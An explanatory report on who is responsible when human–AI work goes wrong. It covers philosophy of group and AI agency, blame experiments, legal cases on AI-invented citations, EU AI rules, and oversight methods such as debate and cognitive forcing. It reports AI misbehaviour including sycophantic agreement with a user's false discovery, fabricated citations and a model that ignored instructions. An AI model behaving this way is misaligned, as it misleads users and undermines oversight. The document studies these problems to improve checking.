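The standard example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, but he warns against arguing that a group must be responsible simply because it would be unwelcome if no one were. Some harms, such as an unforeseeable stampede in a town centre, may be nobody's responsibility.

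A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members believes, which is one reason to doubt that a group's responsibility is only the responsibility of its members. In List's example, three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if the answers to three questions are all yes.

| Question | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
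| Did the defendant do the act? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract forbid it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on each of the three questions and derives its verdict from the results, it finds the defendant liable, even though every judge thinks the defendant is not liable. A research team could overclaim in a paper in the same way if it voted separately on whether an effect was real, whether the treatment caused it and whether it would hold for other patients.

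The researcher, the co-author and the model probably don't form a group agent. List excludes crowds and people who merely do something together, such as carrying furniture downstairs. A group agent needs goals and beliefs of its own, and procedures for making moral judgements and acting on them. As a group, two people who shared a chatbot for an afternoon have none of these. It may still help to study the three as one reasoning system, because that requires much less than group agency does.

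The authors' institute is a better candidate. It could be responsible for having no rule about who checks an AI's edits, even if no employee was at fault. Individuals may also be responsible for how they ran, authorised or designed the organisation, but List thinks these individual responsibilities do not necessarily account for all of the responsibility.

Philosophers have only begun to study groups that include AI. The first talk at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* was about whether a group agent made up of humans and AI could be blameworthy.

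### Could the model be answerable?

Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI*, a post about the company's research, says that the people who build AI systems are responsible for the systems' behaviour, and that this responsibility "cannot be delegated to or shared with models". It describes models as extending patterns in human language without the lived contact with the world that corrects people's beliefs. Killoran and Park reach the same conclusion because they think responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. They also fear that companies will use the algorithm to avoid responsibility if people treat it as the responsible party.

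Parts of Microsoft's argument are doubtful. Microsoft claims that models are structurally unable to produce genuinely new relations between concepts, which is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A model that runs tests also gets some correction from the world. But being good at mathematics doesn't make a model a moral agent, so the conclusion could be right even if this argument for it is weak.

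The strongest published case for the other side is List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Many people accept that a corporation can act and be responsible, even though it isn't a human being. List argues that an AI system could qualify in the same way, with electronic parts in place of social ones. To be an agent, something needs only states that work as beliefs and goals, and the capacity to act on them. List's earlier paper allows that even a thermostat can be interpreted as meeting this standard. To be responsible, an AI would also have to meet the three conditions for groups. List sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, and consciousness isn't one of the conditions.

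List anticipates the objection that humans must bear the responsibility because they design, own and operate every AI. He replies that parents help to make their children who they are, but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Humans remain responsible for their own part in designing, authorising or operating the system, and List doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses them. But their responsibility may not cover everything the system does. He is mainly concerned with systems that make high-stakes decisions fairly autonomously, so a model that shortens an abstract is at best a marginal case.

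Even so, the model does quite well on two of List's conditions. The long abstract it was given included the age limit, and it could have cut other words instead. It is harder to say whether it can be guided by moral judgements. Many models can explain why a result in people under 65 should not be extended to all adults, but this matters only if it affects what they write. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more, which counts against those models, though newer ones may do better. One bad abstract is weak evidence that a model cannot be guided by moral judgements, since people also fail to act on their principles. Better results would probably not change Killoran and Park's view, because they think a system can imitate intentional action without having moral agency.

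If some future model did qualify as morally responsible, the developer and both authors would be exactly as responsible as before, provided Zimmerman is right that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Microsoft's rule is therefore sound in one sense, since builders can't reduce their own responsibility by assigning some to the model. It doesn't follow that a model could never be responsible.

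Demanding an answer from the model would achieve little at present. It can produce reasons for its edit, but they may not match how it made the edit. It may have no record of the conversation afterwards, and it can't warn the clinics unless somebody gives it the means. A company usually has records, staff and money. List recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are built to be moral agents or if somebody else has agreed to accept liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that the first requirement is too onerous, since there are other ways to check an AI's quality, and that the second works only by relying on existing norms of group responsibility.

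### Blame and the next abstract

Whether or not anyone deserves blame for the first abstract, the authors have new duties once they hear about the injuries. Kiener draws here on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The authors can no longer protect the patients who got hurt, but they can correct the abstract, warn the clinics and explain what happened.

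They should also make the error less likely to happen again, for example by deciding which of them will compare an AI's edits with the original. This duty falls on anyone who can do something useful, whether or not they were at fault, so it may extend to the journal, and to the developer once somebody reports the problem.

A warning also changes who deserves blame next time. If the model drops another limit from the authors' second paper and again nobody compares the versions, the authors may have taken as much care as before. But they now know what can go wrong, so the same care is no longer reasonable. The lawyers in Lacey v. State Farm already knew what could go wrong when they sent a revised brief without checking the remaining citations.

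## Whom do people and the law hold responsible?

Even if nobody deserves blame for the back-pain abstract, the injured patients will probably blame someone, and a court may have to decide who pays them. In experiments, people usually hold the human in a human–AI pair more responsible than the AI. Courts, journals and legislators also look for a person or organisation to hold responsible, generally one with a particular role, such as the lawyer who signs a brief or the company that makes a product.

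### A loan team and a car

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies in which 1,801 people imagined a team of two handling loan applications. One member was always a person. The other was an AI system for some participants and a second person for the rest. Participants learned that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and divided the responsibility using sliders from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more to the first person. In some versions participants imagined being that person, and in others they judged somebody else.

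| Study, person judged and mistake | Partner is an AI | Partner is a person | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: oneself, discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2: someone else, falsified finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2: someone else, filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3: oneself, loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4: oneself, discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |
| 4: someone else, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |

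The effect size d is read like Hedges' g, so these effects range from small to fairly large. In every comparison, participants assigned the person more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. This held even when participants judged themselves, although people often try to avoid blame.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as confined by its instructions and role, so the human is the one who could have questioned or overridden a decision. In the second study, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference. But participants gave those ratings after dividing the responsibility, so some may have rated the person as more autonomous because they had just blamed that person. Two other explanations had less support. Participants with an AI partner did not feel a significantly greater threat to their self-worth,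 and how much of a mind participants saw in their partner did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

The studies covered only imagined lending mistakes and were not preregistered. The shared slider also makes it impossible to tell whether people blamed the human more or merely thought that an AI can't take blame. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the correct answer because the scenarios gave no reason to single anyone out. That is debatable, since anyone who believes that an AI cannot be morally responsible has a good reason to move the slider towards the human. Answers also varied more when the partner was an AI. For the falsified finances, the standard deviation was 22.7 points with an AI and 10.8 with a second person, so people seem to agree much less about how to divide responsibility between a person and an AI than between two people.

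An earlier set of experiments appears to show the opposite, that an AI takes some of the responsibility away from the human. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that warned by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately, on scales from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, the driver's average responsibility rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant's was 47 points higher.

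The assistant received much more credit than blame. Its rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the crash happened, while the driver's rating hardly changed. Participants also described the assistant as a tool, which is odd, since people don't usually hold tools responsible.

In a follow-up with 194 people, the warning device had no AI, and its responsibility rating did not rise when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool. The evidence for this is good for the device's rating but weaker for the driver's, which was also 17 points lower when the ordinary device was active. The researchers' main analysis found that this drop could be due to chance, but it is not so different from the 28-point drop with an AI.

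Both sets of findings can be true because they compare the AI with different things. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced it with a human colleague, whereas Longin and colleagues switched it off or replaced it with a simpler device. A working AI may relieve a person of some blame, but less than a second person would. In both studies the human gets the larger share, and after a crash with an active assistant the driver still scored 68 points higher than the AI. The measures also differ, since separate ratings can both rise, but raising one party's share on a shared slider lowers the other's.

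If the same pattern holds outside banks and cars, an analyst would probably get more blame for overstated claims in a report when a chatbot helped write it than when a colleague did. Neither study tested this, and neither compared a colleague, an AI and an ordinary tool in one experiment.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding up in a crash.

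One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without those readings the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly the plane without its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

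The stall warning made things worse. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the tubes froze.

The official investigation found several causes, including the crew's training and the design of the feedback they received, but many news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish argues that because the autopilot had handed over in time, as its certification required, only the humans could officially have failed. She does not claim that they flew well. A US aviation rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls.

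Elish was writing about public blame rather than legal liability, and in this case the two now differ. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding that their mistakes could not be proven to have caused the crash. The appeal judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Newsday (2026) reports that Air France was accused of not training crews for iced-up sensors, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines or ensure such training.

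Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both said they would appeal. Airbus (2026) points out that the ruling contradicts the investigating judges, who dismissed the case in 2019. The judges disagreed about the crash's legal consequences even though its physical causes are well understood. The phrase "solely and entirely" may go too far, because the investigation counted pilot error among the causes. But the pilots had died, and the court's task was to judge the two companies.

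Not every failure creates a moral crumple zone. Elish contrasts the crash with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had already traced the fault to the software after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and they were visibly at the controls.

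The back-pain abstract's authors are in that position, because readers can see their names but not the model's edit. The lawyers in Lacey v. State Farm are a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because their control wasn't limited.

### Signing for what an AI wrote

So far, courts have shown little interest in treating the AI as a separate wrongdoer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died relied on the airline's chatbot, which said passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this. The company argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website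 against another.

Lawyers get less sympathy, because they are supposed to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI, but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

Many similar cases have followed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court documents, usually fake citations. It listed 1,455 cases in May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a software vendor that has analysed the data. Some courts only issue a warning instead of a fine, and many of the people involved are representing themselves rather than acting as lawyers. The database leaves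 out fake citations that nobody noticed.

Under the US federal rules, whoever signs, files or argues for a document has a duty to make a reasonable inquiry. The Supreme Court explained in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the lawyer who signs cannot leave the check to a trusted partner or subordinate, because the signature means that the lawyer has personally judged the document to be sound. A 1993 amendment made law firms jointly responsible in most cases but did not remove the signer's duty.

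Some courts now specify what a lawyer must check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one state's court rules under which filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Using a specialised tool doesn't remove the need to check. The library cites a 2025 study in which AI legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time.

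The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, agrees and holds human authors fully responsible for any AI-produced text in their papers.

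The medical editors define authorship to include agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy. Authors should also be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part. Under these rules, both authors are accountable for the age limit lost from the back-pain paper, whoever or whatever removed it. The rules don't assign anyone to compare the short abstract with the long one, and an AI's edits may not belong to any author's part.

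### The EU's duties of oversight

Lawyers and authors take on a duty by signing. The European Union's AI Act instead requires organisations to appoint someone to oversee an AI. The Act's main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help judges interpret the law.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), interpret the output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before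 anyone acts on it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and tell the provider about certain risks and incidents. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the limits are lower for small companies). The Act's duties fall on the provider and the deployer, so it does not make the individual overseer liable for a missed error. An employer can still discipline that person, and other laws may apply.

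None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and a year later for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Compensation without proof of fault

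The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who should pay when a defective product injures someone. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

The new directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. They have to prove three things:

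- the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires
- they suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers
- the defect caused the damage

Proving this could be hard with a language model, so the directive lets courts help the claimant. A judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the judge can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time.

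A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm. Suppose patients sued the developer of the model that shortened the back-pain abstract, and a court found the model defective. The developer would owe them full compensation even if the authors had been careless, though it might be able to recover some of the money from the authors.

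It is doubtful that a court would get that far. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result under the old directive. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper's health column told readers to leave a horseradish poultice on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the printed newspaper was not defective just because its advice was wrong. The abstract is information in the same sense, but the model that produced it is software, which is a product, and it is unclear how courts will treat a harmful sentence that a product generates.

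Under the directive, people can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. They cannot claim for purely financial losses, and believing something false does not count as damage in itself.

### Can a named person do the job?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examines 41 policies and criticizes them for assuming that people can supervise algorithms effectively, when much of the evidence suggests they can't. Reviewers often follow bad advice, and they are often wrong when they overrule an algorithm.

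Green's second objection is that the rules do harm even when the reviewer makes no difference. An agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. The rules also make that person a moral crumple zone. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who usually didn't choose the algorithm and can't repair it.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court reasoned in part that the score would not decide the sentence, because the judge could disagree with it. But the judge's freedom to disagree guards against errors only if the judge can tell when the score is wrong.

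Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and that the public should then get to review and approve the plan. Policy has not moved far in this direction. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government AI policy.

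The final AI Act partly meets Green's objections to the 2021 proposal by adding a requirement that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. But people who know about automation bias can still be affected by it. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still made more wrong diagnoses when the AI's advice was bad.

The best reply to Green is that a named person has a reason to check. The Supreme Court made this argument about signatures, and some experimental evidence supports it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task like the one in the study comparing individuals with two-person crews. Participants who knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. The citation check that the special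 master ordered in Lacey v. State Farm is also consistent with the argument.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different tasks. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, so the threat of a sanction gives a careless lawyer a reason to check. A caseworker who sees a risk score, but not the data behind it or what happened in similar cases, has little way to check it, however strong the incentive. They can follow the score or reject it, and may be blamed either way. Even for lawyers, it is unclear how well sanctions work. The growing number of fake citations could mean that sanctions deter few people, or just that more people use AI and more judges look for its mistakes.

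Who has the incentive to prevent errors also matters, because a reviewer can stop one bad output, but only the developer can retrain the model and only the employer can give the reviewer more time. Rules that make developers and employers pay for errors are therefore less open to Green's criticism than rules that rely on the reviewer alone.

### Errors that fall between the rules

A one-sentence rule can give someone the task and the authority to catch an unowned error, but giving them the information they need is harder. The table applies the rules above to earlier cases, including some in which the error was not strictly unowned.

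| Error | Most relevant rule | Does it reach the error? |
|---|---|---|
| False citations in Lacey v. State Farm | Duty to make a reasonable inquiry before filing | Yes, and the lawyers could easily have checked |
| Age limit missing from the back-pain abstract | Authorship rules | Partly, since both authors must answer for it but neither had the job of comparing the versions |
| Allan Brooks's "discovery" | Product liability, if a similar case arose in the EU | Only if the chatbot was defective and caused a medically recognised illness |
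| "Unsolved" Erdős problems | None of these | No, because a post on social media needs no signature or named reviewer |
| Sakana's faulty speed test | None of these | No, unless the code went into a product that injured someone |

The AI Act's oversight duties don't appear in the table because none of these systems did a job on the Act's high-risk list. The imaginary bank in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments, however, used AI to assess people's creditworthiness, which is on the list. From December 2027, a real bank in the EU that used such a system would have to assign someone with the competence and authority to overrule it.

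That person might still miss the discrimination if they see one application at a time, because each refusal can look reasonable. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions across groups of applicants. The bank's separate duty to monitor the system could cover that comparison, but only if the bank assigns it to someone who has the data.

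## Which changes to the exchange between person and AI reduce overclaiming?

A legal duty to check an AI's work often takes effect only after the reviewer has read a fluent answer and stopped doubting it. Other measures act while the person and the AI are still reasoning. Warning users about sycophancy and limiting a chatbot to true statements each help somewhat, but neither was enough in the simulations of long conversations. Researchers have therefore tried changing who answers first, who objects, what a reviewer sees and how developers train the model.

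Most of the experiments count how often people accept a wrong answer. This count is cruder than a measure of overclaiming, which comes in degrees, but accepting wrong answers and overclaiming share many causes.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Medicine has long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether it works with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the three forcing versions, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds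 for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI shown | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion straight away. But it made no real difference over all the questions, with 57% correct compared with 56%. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were right, these averages imply that accuracy on the meals with right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to make people more sceptical in general, which helps only if the AI is wrong often enough or its errors are serious enough.

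Participants also rated the most protective designs lowest. On the full task, the gain was statistically clear only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The three forcing versions did about equally well, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than waiting.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested only the effect of whether people make a judgment before or after seeing an AI's assessment. Participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty, with a fictitious AI's assessment shown either before or after they decided. Wrong assessments reduced their accuracy more when people saw them before judging. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see the prediction first and then confirm or change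 it, and they disagree only 3.2% of the time.

When the AI is strong, people may gain nothing by answering before they consult it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US doctors worked on difficult written cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who answered before consulting it scored 82%, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher. The AI's own answers scored at least as well as either group's, so the doctors had little to gain by forming their own view first. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is bad.

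One flaw in the procedure was that doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The system's instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. Answering first keeps the AI from influencing the person's answer. It is safer to write that answer somewhere the model can't see it, so that it doesn't influence the model's analysis.

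Committing to an answer might also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers sometimes differed from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, their odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower. Keeping a first answer helps when confident people are usually right, but it is harmful when they already believe an overclaim before the AI responds.

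Another kind of forcing makes people answer questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify each plan's assumptions, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors, but its advantage was statistically significant only over the what-if group, not over the group that got no questions. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between such designs.

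Methods for reducing overclaiming should let people answer "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), just being able to ask an AI almost eliminated such answers. It might help if people wrote down what they don't know before opening the chatbot, although the studies did not test this.

### Appointing someone to disagree

A person who has reached a sound judgement alone may still abandon it in a meeting. To prevent this, Janis proposed appointing a devil's advocate, and early experiments gave the idea some support. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups told to seek consensus, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions.

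Assigned dissent seems to work less well than sincere dissent. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that a dissenter who really held the minority view stimulated better thinking than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, perhaps because people can discount an objection when they know the speaker has to make it. A devil's advocate may also not know the objection that a silent colleague has in mind.

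An AI could challenge the majority in a group discussion or pass on an objection from someone reluctant to speak up. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 96 people in groups of four. Three members of each group played senior staff and one played a junior who disagreed with them. In one condition, a language model read the discussion and every eight turns posted a question that challenged the majority. In the other, the junior could also privately send objections to the model, which reworded them and posted them among its own challenges so that nobody could tell which were the junior's.

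When the model raised its own challenges, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. Letting juniors send dissent privately through the AI got them to contribute more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues had expected juniors to feel safer with their identity hidden. They warn that relaying dissent through an AI can make it easier for a group to discount.

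The study measured how people felt and participated, not whether groups avoided errors. The closest evidence on errors comes from Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems. In it, people accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from an AI when they were shown arguments for and against each answer, but the effect was uncertain.

### A reviewer who doesn't know whose idea it is

People who think they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot are often advised to show the work to a model that has never seen it, without saying whose work it is. This hides the author's opinion, removes the earlier conversation and may bring in a different model. No controlled experiment seems to have tested the whole procedure on overclaims, but there is some evidence about each part.

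Withholding the user's opinion from the model has the best support, because a user's wrong guess can change the model's answer. The doctors' trial suggests that telling the model to ignore the opinion is a poor substitute.

Checking a claim outside the conversation that produced it probably helps too. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues found that models corrected their own wrong claims far more often when the same words appeared to come from another source. Changing the model but keeping the conversation helps less, since the other models that reporters placed in the middle of Allan Brooks's chat also went along with him.

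A different model adds more when its mistakes differ more from the first model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, with panels of three people on the same questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model. By the earlier formula for correlated reviewers, two models are worth about 1.25 independent reviewers, and a model and a panel about 1.42. A fresh model is still worth trying because it costs almost nothing, but a few people with no stake in the idea would add more.

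A user can also ask "Could you be wrong?" in the same chat to get the model to supply evidence it left out. *Could you be wrong* (2025) illustrates this with the claim that too much choice makes people unhappy or unable to decide. ChatGPT's first answer explained the effect and gave evidence for it, but left out the failed replications and a meta-analysis of 50 experiments in which the average effect was close to zero. The example is a demonstration rather than a trial, and the question works only if the model has access to the missing evidence.

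A reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier conversation may object to a claim whose support it hasn't seen. The author then has to judge whether the objection is right, which is what they wanted help with.

### Two models argue and a person decides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges between them. They hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

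Early tests of debate with people had mixed results. In a 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used longer debates between human experts who could quote from a story that the judges couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Part of this benefit probably came from the quotations. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges. When the judge already had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly.

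Two recent experiments tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants questioned GPT-4o models that argued about factual claims and cited sources. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to debate unfamiliar scientific topics, and participants read three short turns from each side. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

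| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. With fewer than 100 people in each of those two groups, the gap between 57.6% and 48.8% could also be due to chance. The single adviser is also a weak comparison, because it argued for the wrong answer half the time, and ordinary chatbots are wrong much less often. Still, a single adviser can be persuasive. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a wrong adviser contradicted people who had been right, only 49% of their final answers were still right.

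Rahman and colleagues' results on confidence bear more directly on overclaiming. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, where 0 is perfect. People scored 0.231 after a debate. After hearing from one adviser, they scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate before giving a final answer, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. Collecting verdicts separately takes less effort and seems to be just as accurate.

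A single independent critique may give most of the benefit of a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a programming or logic problem, another said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings, the judge was clearly more accurate with the critique than with only the first model's defense of its answer. In those three, it accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

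In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge often repeated the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to prove a rule, and all the judges were AI models. But the explanation plausibly applies to people too, because someone who can't run a counterexample has only another opinion to weigh.

Debate takes time, about 11 minutes per claim in Rahman and colleagues' study. Judges can also respond to style instead of substance. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical techniques moved people's verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

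### Help that leaves the rater's judgement intact

Shi and colleagues mainly studied how AI can help the people who check AI. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model's reply was deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever either the panel or Claude Sonnet had it would have raised the score to 78.0%.

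Two kinds of help for raters were tested, both designed with human weaknesses in mind. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons. Raters saw the answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that they would not simply defer to its top answer. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater.

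| | Unassisted | With three candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People right when Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The small change in the overall score hides a large loss. When Sonnet was right, assisted people did 7.3 points better. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of questions and wrong on 34.7%, so the net effect was

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

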